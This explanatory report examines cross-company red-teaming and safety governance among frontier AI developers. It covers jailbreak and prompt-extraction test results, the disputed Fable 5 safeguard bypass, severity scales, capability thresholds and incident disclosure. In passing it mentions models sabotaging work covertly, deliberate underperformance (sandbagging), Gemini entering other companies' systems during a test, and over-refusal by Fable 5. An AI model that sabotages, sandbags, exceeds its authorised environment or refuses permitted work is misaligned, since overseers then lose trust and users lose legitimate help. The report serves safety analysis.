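OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models and found different weaknesses. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's errors. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI reasoning models refused less often but made more things up. The Claude models were very good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test of whether a user could extract a hidden password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3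 all had perfect scores.

Both companies found o3 relatively hard to misuse in tests they had designed separately, which is more persuasive than either result alone. But the choice of test still mattered. When Anthropic used a different automated auditor, which made many short attempts instead of holding long conversations, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

Each company's unfamiliarity with the other's models also distorted some results. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not support the model. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the OpenAI models' trouble with the test set-up. OpenAI, in turn, tested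 Claude with some attacks that people had developed against particular OpenAI models. It reused these attacks unchanged, so they may have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

The two companies followed only part of the full procedure. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each later reported improvements in newer models. But each measured those improvements itself, without a retest by the original tester. Customers had also been using the tested models for some time, so any weakness the exercise revealed would come too late to prevent their release.

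OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standardised tools. Anthropic thought coordinating them took substantial effort and expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to publish its test materials so that any developer could use them without negotiating with a rival.

### The plans for more mutual testing

On 21 September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement to test each other's models. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* summarises the report, which relied on one person who knew about the talks. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would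 have promised not to keep the other's data. It was unclear whether they had completed the agreement, and neither company commented.

Later accounts disagree about whether the talks continued. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies were still negotiating, and Fladgate repeated this at the end of October. Ehsan wrote that they had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. Neither company has announced a signed agreement. The safest conclusion is that they negotiated terms, with no public evidence that they went further.

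The 2025 exercise applied only to models already on sale, so even a signed contract would have covered much the same testing. The contract's main advantage would have been to make it harder for either company to withdraw after an embarrassing result.

In July, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. He also wanted rivals to review models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. At the All-In Summit in September, he proposed that each company give its competitors early API access to a model it planned to release. The competitors would run their own safety tests and warn the public if the developer left a serious problem unfixed.

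Musk wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to test one another's models. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he admitted that the system might be imperfect and that his competitors had not accepted it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". No developer is known to have given its rivals access on these terms.

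Legal liability is central to the proposal. Musk expects a developer to hesitate to ignore a rival's warning, because anyone harmed later could use the warning as evidence in court. Ehsan argues that liability would discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme, because joining creates a written record of known risks that they could avoid by staying out. Both effects are plausible. Liability would make members more careful, but it would also give a company's lawyers a good reason to advise against joining. A rule that bound every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

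The exchange would also be unequal. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk himself named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders. They would therefore be showing their unreleased models to companies with less to show in return. An outside tester could give the leaders the same warning without that disadvantage.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was a public product with strong safeguards, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

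Within three days, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around them. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, as the procedure requires. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a previously scheduled call with administration officials, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. The White House asked Amazon to speak to the Treasury secretary, and the National Security Agency reportedly joined the discussions.

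On 12 June the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably tell users' nationality in real time (@IT, *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働*, 2026). On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

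Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's finding had led to the ban, but people disagreed about how serious the finding was. In June Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and Transformer mentions an independent security expert who thought the finding was minor. A week after the suspension, outsiders still did not know whether the method was severe or even counted as a jailbreak. They also did not know whether officials had acted out of concern for national security or hostility to Anthropic. The Commerce Department had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release and had not told Anthropic to hold it back.

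Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks examining the finding. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same software flaws. Every model in the comparison could also reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass was real but gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. However, the published comparison comes from Anthropic's side, and Anthropic had a strong interest in the bypass being judged minor.

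To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI, the government's testing office, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. The 2025 exercise had lacked such an outside retest. But the 99% figure covers only the reported method, and the new classifier also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much.

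### A common measure of severity

Companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious the Fable 5 finding was. While the model was still offline, Politico reported that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for future jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic said it had begun work on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. It argued that a common standard would help developers decide which findings to deal with first and describe the risk consistently to government.

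Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It is based on four measures, which @IT describes as how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how wide a range of attacks it supports, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain the method. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework uses similar measures.

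The first measure would have changed the argument in June, because officials could have asked immediately whether weaker models gave the same help. According to Anthropic's evidence, they did, so the finding would have scored low for added capability, however easily it got past the safeguards. The scale therefore separates the failure of a safeguard from the danger of the capability it was meant to block. A company could still be right to fix a low-scoring jailbreak quickly, because the same method might expose a more dangerous capability in the next model.

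An association that adopts a scale would still have to decide who gives the score. The tester may want a finding to look serious while the developer wants it to look trivial, and both can defend different answers about how easily an attacker could use it. Both drafts also concentrate on cyberattacks, so they are little help in grading a jailbreak that exposes biological knowledge. For serious disputes, an association would need a small panel of graders who work for neither company and see the evidence before they learn whose model it concerns.

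### Estimating how many flaws remain

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how many problems testers have missed, as well as which ones they have found. Two independent teams can estimate the number missed from the overlap between their lists of findings. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Two teams test the same model. Team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If team B is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are also about 30% of the total, which makes the total about 100:

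estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

Now suppose that 24 flaws appear on both lists. The estimate falls to (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50. Together, the teams know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 flaws, so only about four seem to remain undiscovered.

The estimate from the second result may be too low, because the calculation assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the other team. Teams with similar methods break this assumption because they notice the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, but 50 of them appear only in long conversations and both teams use only short ones. The teams could easily produce the overlap of 24 and conclude that four flaws remained, when the true number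 was 54.

The estimate can also be far too high if one team looks only for cyber flaws and the other only for biological ones, because their lists will hardly overlap. The teams also have to agree on when two findings are the same flaw, since counting one weakness as five changes every number in the calculation. The estimate is most useful when two teams with different methods search the same area, and a developer should treat a low figure from similar teams as a minimum.

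The best technical argument for testing across companies is that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test, and that staff at one company tend to share tools and assumptions, as Bowman and colleagues note. In the 2025 exercise, two teams tested the same six models, but the companies reported scores for types of behaviour and did not publish a matched list of individual flaws, so nobody can calculate from the published results how many flaws both teams found.

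### How shared testing goes wrong

Testers can leak a developer's secrets or use them for their own benefit. A rival with API access can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic's reported promise to keep no data was presumably meant to prevent this, but deletion is hard to prove. A store of unfixed jailbreaks is also an attractive target for hackers. In October 2026, red-teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through weaknesses in a third party's software, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. An association should store working attacks separately from their descriptions, limit who can open the attacks, and delete them when members no longer need them for retests.

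Fear of leaks can also become a reason to hide bad results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. Some control is reasonable, since a report can reveal how a safeguard works. But if the developer can remove the conclusion, readers can't tell a clean result from a suppressed one. A contract could let the developer remove technical details but guarantee that the tester can publish the severity score and say that the developer removed something.

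Shared tests also lose their value when developers train on them. A model that has learned to refuse 500 known prompts may still answer the same requests when they are reworded, so its score improves more than its safety. This can happen by accident, because published test questions can end up in training data. Anthropic's preference for open release makes its tests available to everyone but increases this risk. An association can publish example questions, keep the real ones with an outside tester and replace some of the real ones each round.

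Single prompts and refusal rates are the easiest test materials to share. But Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that they may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A shared test set should therefore include whole scenarios, even though these cost more to run and grade.

Rivals who test each other repeatedly may also become lenient, and two dominant companies that approve each other's models could present a private bargain as a safety check. The 2025 reports don't look lenient, since each company published real weaknesses in the other's models. But no release depended on the results, and the temptation to be lenient would be much stronger if a bad grade could delay a product worth billions. Blind grading helps, as does randomly choosing which company tests which model.

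The opposite danger is that a company will use a finding against a competitor. A developer could use Musk's public alarm to damage a rival's launch just before its own, and a false alarm could take weeks to disprove. In the Fable 5 case, a finding of disputed severity kept a competitor's model away from customers for almost three weeks. Nothing public suggests that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, and Amazon stood to lose from the suspension because it had invested $13 billion in the company.

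Members could agree not to use findings in advertising, and to give the model's developer a fixed time to respond before they tell anyone else. They should not promise to keep findings from the authorities. A tester who believes a model is about to help someone cause serious harm must be free to warn the government at once, even if the tester works for a competitor and later turns out to be wrong.

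## Agreeing when a capability is too dangerous for open access

After red-teaming shows what a model can do, its developer still has to decide whether to release it. The developer first decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The developer then decides who may use the model and what checks must come first.

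Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show why judging whether a capability is dangerous should stay separate from deciding who gets access. A fair test would give both the same result, since they share an underlying model, but Anthropic offered only Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI also released a model it had judged dangerous. Its ChatGPT Agent was rated "High", the company's second-highest risk level, at its release in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

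Testers can judge a model's capability without knowing what the product would earn. Deciding on access means weighing the benefit to legitimate users against the risk of misuse. A company that makes both judgements at once may be tempted to understate the capability so that it can sell the model.

### From a named harm to an access rule

Anthropic based its first safety policy, in 2023, on if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and non-members such as xAI, Nvidia and Cohere. To turn these into a shared policy, an association's members would have to agree on the harm they want to prevent, the tests to run, the capability level that triggers restrictions, the margin for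 error, the access rules and a review date.

Developers start by defining the harm precisely enough to test for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends describing the attacker, the weakness they exploit, each stage of the attack and the likely damage, then looking for the stages where attackers now get stuck. A model that removes one of these bottlenecks could make a new attack possible, whereas speeding up an easy stage adds little danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

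The members then choose tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model tries to solve set hacking challenges in a closed environment. A cyber range simulates a whole network. In a controlled trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum warns that capture-the-flag results are hard to compare because developers equip their models differently, and that cyber ranges have no active defenders. Most thresholds are based on how much a model helps a person. Controlled trials come closest to measuring this, but they need human volunteers and take longer than automated tests.

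Developers currently have few tests in common. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite in connection with cyber risk. SWE-bench Verified is the only one that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite, and it measures ordinary software repair rather than hacking.

Next, the members decide what level counts as dangerous. They could base it on training computation, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the probability of harm, which matters most but is very hard to estimate. Most developers use capability as a compromise.

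Thresholds also need a margin for error, so that a developer acts before its model reaches the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, but dropped the number in October 2024 because the science could not support such a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) also admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer.

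A model's margin below a risk threshold can disappear quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios reports that OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level for cyber risk.

Members should set the access rules before they see any test results, when nobody yet has a product to protect. The rules can range from public release with safeguards to a complete halt in development. They can also differ by request. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic allows some cyber-related prompts to Fable 5, monitors others and blocks the rest.

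Finally, the members set a review date. Google reviews its framework at least once a year. That may be too slow, since Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, three months after rewriting the whole policy. New tools can also make an old model more dangerous, so OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An association should reopen a decision before the review date whenever a new tool or jailbreak changes what a released model can do.

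### How the companies' thresholds compare

The table summarises the thresholds for biological and cyber risk at three companies. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting them in August 2026. Anthropic's thresholds come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google's framework covers the models of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

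| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Tracked level: help for actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
| Biology, higher level | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole process without a human | The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon | Critical level: help for the same actors, with additional expected harm on a severe scale |
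| Cyber, lower level | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None in this policy | None |
| Cyber, higher level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | None in this policy | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
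| Baseline for measuring help | Tools available in 2021 (biology) | Best AI models of 2023 (new weapons) | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic assesses cyber risk in a separate policy, which it publishes to comply with California law. Anthropic explains that this policy covers cyber offence and has its own tiers. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk. An association comparing its members' rules would have to read all of these documents together.

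Developers use "critical" for different levels of danger. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google's critical levels are the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, which is closer to OpenAI's High level. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level for cyber risk if it gives low-skilled attackers meaningful help in finding and exploiting major weaknesses. A model that could coach beginners through serious attacks but not carry one out alone could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and at most High at OpenAI.

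The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a new model gives attackers the same help as a rival's public model, Google would count all of that help, because it compares the model with a world without generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools, so Amazon could count none of it. Under Amazon's approach, a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold, even if together they made attacks much easier. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but eventually almost every new model will exceed it. Members would do better to measure capability against a fixed baseline and consider what rivals already offer only when deciding on access.

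The companies also assume different attackers. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, while both of Google's concern actors with low to medium resources. A model that could replace a world-class specialist for the team Anthropic describes, but could not guide anyone less skilled, would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably OpenAI's Critical threshold, but neither of Google's.

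Identical wording wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because many of the thresholds depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what "significant" means. At OpenAI, an internal safety group considers the test results together with all the other evidence, and Google concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

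The Frontier Model Forum has started to build a common vocabulary. It published briefs on thresholds in February 2025 and on preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations that March. By 2026 it saw its members converging on two cyber thresholds, one for models that significantly help non-experts and one for models that carry out attacks from start to finish on their own. The most useful next step would be for members to agree on a baseline year and a description of the attacker, because they could do so without settling how much danger is acceptable.

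### When the score is close to the line

**Illustration.** The numbers here are invented. An association decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. A developer tries its new model on 100 such tasks, and the model solves 55. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score, so 55% is only an estimate. The usual formula gives its margin of error:

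standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

95% interval = 55% ± (1.96 × 5 points) ≈ 45% to 65%

Developer A goes by the best estimate, concludes that the model has crossed the threshold and restricts it. Developer B restricts a model only if the whole interval is above 50%, so it releases the same model to everyone. Both are honest and have read the result correctly. Chance could also have changed the score, since a model that can really solve 55% of such tasks would solve fewer than 50 in about 13% of 100-task tests.

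More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model solved tasks at the same rate, the results would be:

| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45% to 65% | Restrict | Release |
| 400 | 220 | Just over 50% to just under 60% | Restrict | Restrict, barely |
| 1,000 | 550 | 52% to 58% | Restrict | Restrict |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when experts have to write each one.

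A safety margin takes fewer resources. If the members agree to act at 40%, the original interval of 45% to 65% lies entirely above that level, and both developers restrict the model. They could still disagree about a weaker model that solves 45 tasks, because its interval runs from about 35% to 55%. The margin moves the disagreement to models that are less likely to be dangerous, but legitimate users lose open access to some models that never reached 50%.

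The members could instead agree that a developer must restrict a model unless the whole interval is *below* 50%. To avoid restriction, the model could solve at most 40 of 100 tasks, or almost 47% of 1,000 tasks. This would give a developer that wanted to release its model a reason to pay for a larger test, whereas under developer B's rule, a small and uncertain test makes release easier.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about its Astra model, and gave a warning without first proving that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not "rule out" that possibility.

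The statistical interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the tester chose. It does not account for errors that arise because the model saw the answers in training or did badly with poor tools supplied by the testers. A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. A larger test with the same fault would narrow the interval without correcting the error, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends basing a verdict on several kinds of evidence.

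Sometimes testing cannot settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. An association could likewise have members apply the stricter safeguards when they cannot agree whether a model has crossed a threshold.

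### Trusted access in practice

Trusted access means releasing a dangerous capability only to vetted users, such as security teams. The developer then has to show that the people it admits will not cause severe harm, whereas for a public release it has to show that its safeguards will stop attackers who try to get round them. Since 2024, Anthropic has required intensive red-teaming for systems open to everyone. For sufficiently trusted users, it requires a combination of access controls and monitoring instead.

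In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to vet partners on how trustworthy they were and whether their intended use was beneficial. Either criterion could rule out an applicant, such as an established company with a vague project or an unknown researcher with an excellent one. Anthropic's current policy allows trusted users to be exempted from its classifiers, so a security team could ask for help that an ordinary customer would not get.

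Project Glasswing is Anthropic's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among its partners. These companies maintain software that billions of people use, so helping them find weaknesses first could protect many others. But they are large enough to pass almost any vetting process. The main advantage of starting with a small group is that its members can repair weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model, though this head start ends when another developer releases one.

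The US government also wanted a say in who could join Glasswing. Transformer mentions reports that Anthropic had expanded it without the government's permission, but says it was unclear whether this influenced the White House's decision to place export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The government later chose which US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and it could overrule an association's list of approved users in the same way.

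In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber risk, and that it was strengthening its safeguards throughout training. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model for cyber risk and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The more widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

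OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one part of Astra's training for two weeks, but it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But a developer has the strongest motive to loosen a rule when that rule is about to block a valuable model. An association could require an outside panel to approve any change that would apply to a model already in testing.

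### Who loses when access is restricted

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called it reckless to shut down Mythos and Fable and argued that openness helps defenders more than attackers. He was objecting to the government's action, not Glasswing's entry rules, but his argument applies to any restriction that keeps out defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face found that the safeguards on leading US models got in the way of its investigation.

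Foreign governments also worried about losing access. Transformer reports that leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would guarantee their countries access to advanced models. The US government had just denied two models to all foreign nationals. Such a scheme would make access depend partly on a country's relations with the United States, whereas Anthropic's 2024 criteria concern the individual partner. The two approaches could be combined if each government vetted its own hospitals, power companies and security agencies and the developers accepted the results. But guaranteeing access to every organisation in a country would be risky.

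Vetting is hard to do well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials or change jobs after approval, that a legitimate organisation may employ someone who intends harm, and that checking applicants by hand is slow. Smaller organisations may not have the staff to meet strict requirements. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software may have no employer to vouch for them, although a flaw in that software could expose thousands of companies.

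An association could reduce these burdens by checking an applicant's identity and credentials once and giving the evidence to any member the applicant approaches. Each member should still decide for itself whether to grant access. A mistaken joint refusal would shut an applicant out of every leading model, and any joint refusal could count as an unlawful boycott under competition law. Members should give refused applicants a reason and let them appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Members could also reserve places for small organisations, which would face lighter entry checks but closer monitoring.

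### A common minimum or the same rule for everyone

Under full uniformity, every member would use the same thresholds, tests and access rules. Users could not shop around for the most permissive company, and governments could easily compare results. But members would also share any mistakes. If the common test missed a dangerous ability, no member would have a different test that might catch it. A member that wanted stricter rules would have to persuade the others first.

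A common minimum lets each developer be stricter if it chooses. Members would still need shared definitions and a few shared tests, or each could claim to meet the minimum by its own standards. A common minimum seems the better choice while the science is changing quickly.

The case for some shared minimum is strong because the companies' own frameworks allow one developer's weak safeguards to affect the rest. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little risk. Anthropic can also take rivals' models into account, but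 its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve a decision that depends heavily on this argument.

Suppose a careless developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. Under their own rules, OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above that developer's, and Google could decide that its next release would make little difference. An agreed minimum for safeguards would stop members from setting off this decline, though an outsider or the developer of an open-weight model still could.

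The minimum could also be too weak. If every member must agree to it, the least cautious one can veto anything stricter than its existing practice. Customers and officials may then treat the minimum as proof of safety, and stricter members will find it harder to justify doing more. A large majority should therefore be enough to raise the minimum. Members should also promise not to weaken their own rules when they join, and should publish any differences between those rules and the minimum.

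Good evidence about competitors could also raise standards. Anthropic has made a conditional promise about models that can automate AI research. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met. An association that checked its members' safeguards could provide much of that information, but Anthropic would still need evidence about any competitor outside it.

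## Disclosing risks and incidents to members, governments and the public

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability, a broken safeguard or an accident can tell the association's other members in confidence, report it to an authority, or publish it. Other developers need technical detail quickly so they can check their own systems. An authority needs to know whom the incident harmed and whether the danger continues, because it can warn victims and order a company to act. The public needs an account that outsiders can check, but rarely needs the working details of an attack.

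A company can report an incident to the authorities without promptly telling the public. In late July 2026, Google learned that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a security test. It told the companies and the US authorities, but the public heard nothing until September.

### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published on 12 May 2026, distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing, direction and purpose. Companies and lawmakers often confuse them.

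| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, mostly before harm occurs | After an incident, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering from it |

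Sharing and reporting need different rules because a company shares by choice but usually reports because a law or an order requires it. The Forum expects companies to share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors. It therefore recommends that sharing a finding should not accidentally trigger a duty to report it. That makes sense for near misses, which other developers can learn from and a regulator may have no time to read. But a company should not be able to avoid a required report by sharing the finding privately instead. An association could settle this by stating that sharing a finding with members neither creates a legal duty to report it nor satisfies an existing one.

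The Forum also wants a precise definition of a reportable incident. A broad definition would give authorities more reports than they could handle, and a vague one would lead companies to report different things. The Forum adds that an authority needs staff who can act on the reports it receives. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have their own reasons to prefer a narrow duty, but a broad duty could indeed overload a small government office.

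The Forum handles only the sharing. In slides with the same title as the brief, presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST (2026), it said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Its scheme also has no separate category for public reports, so it gives members no guidance on when to publish.

### The Forum's sharing agreement

All of the Forum's members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers and technical experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

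- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data, that could compromise a model's safety or security
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use a rival's report to improve their safeguards, tests or monitoring, or to create training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits protect the company that shares the information and help the Forum stay within competition law.

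Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum made sure that researchers at other member companies heard about them. The agreement lets members exchange unpublished material. A year later, the Forum reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including safety protocols and the jailbreak collections already mentioned. The Forum says this led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't describe any of them.

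The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how quickly members are expected to share a serious finding, whether they can withhold an embarrassing one, or what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information.

The published categories of model flaws, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities also do not clearly cover a misconfigured test environment at a supplier that several members use. This kind of fault affected four of the Forum's six members in 2026. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public notice mentions the Forum, so it is unclear whether either company used its channel.

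### A procedure for disclosure

An association needs a reporting trigger that staff can apply on the first day of an incident, before they understand its cause. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's case that its system does not threaten national security. This would catch warning signs before anyone suffers harm, but a developer that made vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. A short list of reportable events would be harder to avoid, and could include a model acting outside its authorised environment, a model or user entering someone else's system without permission, and a failed safeguard on a dangerous capability. Reasonable suspicion of any of these should be enough to start the procedure.

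The developer would then grade the incident. The jailbreak scales described earlier measure how much a bypass helps an attacker, so they are of little use for grading accidents. An association could use a simpler scale to set the deadlines. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Grade | What happened | Affected organisation | Members | Authority | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A safeguard or test boundary failed, without access to anyone else's system or to a high-risk capability | None | Within a week | Only if the law requires it | Included in a yearly count |
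| Breach | A model or user entered someone's system, or a jailbreak exposed a high-risk capability | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days |
| Emergency | Severe harm has begun or could begin soon | At once | Same day | At once | As soon as publication would not help an attacker |

A developer unsure between two grades should use the higher one and lower it later. The association's staff should also be able to raise a grade, since a developer has an interest in calling a breach a near miss.

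The 2025 proposal would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. A 24-hour deadline can avoid this problem if the first notice contains only what the developer has observed and a fuller report follows, perhaps two weeks later.

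An embargo would give members time to check their own systems before the news becomes public. It should have a fixed end date that only the association's staff can extend. It should end early if the news leaks, and should never prevent anyone from telling a victim or an authority.

The association's staff could remove the reporting company's name before passing on a notice. Because the association has only six members, the model's name or a distinctive technique might still identify the company. But anonymity works well when the problem is with a supplier that members share. A warning that one evaluator's test environment had an open internet connection would not show which developer found it. The affected organisation and the authorities should always know which company made the report, because they will have questions for it.

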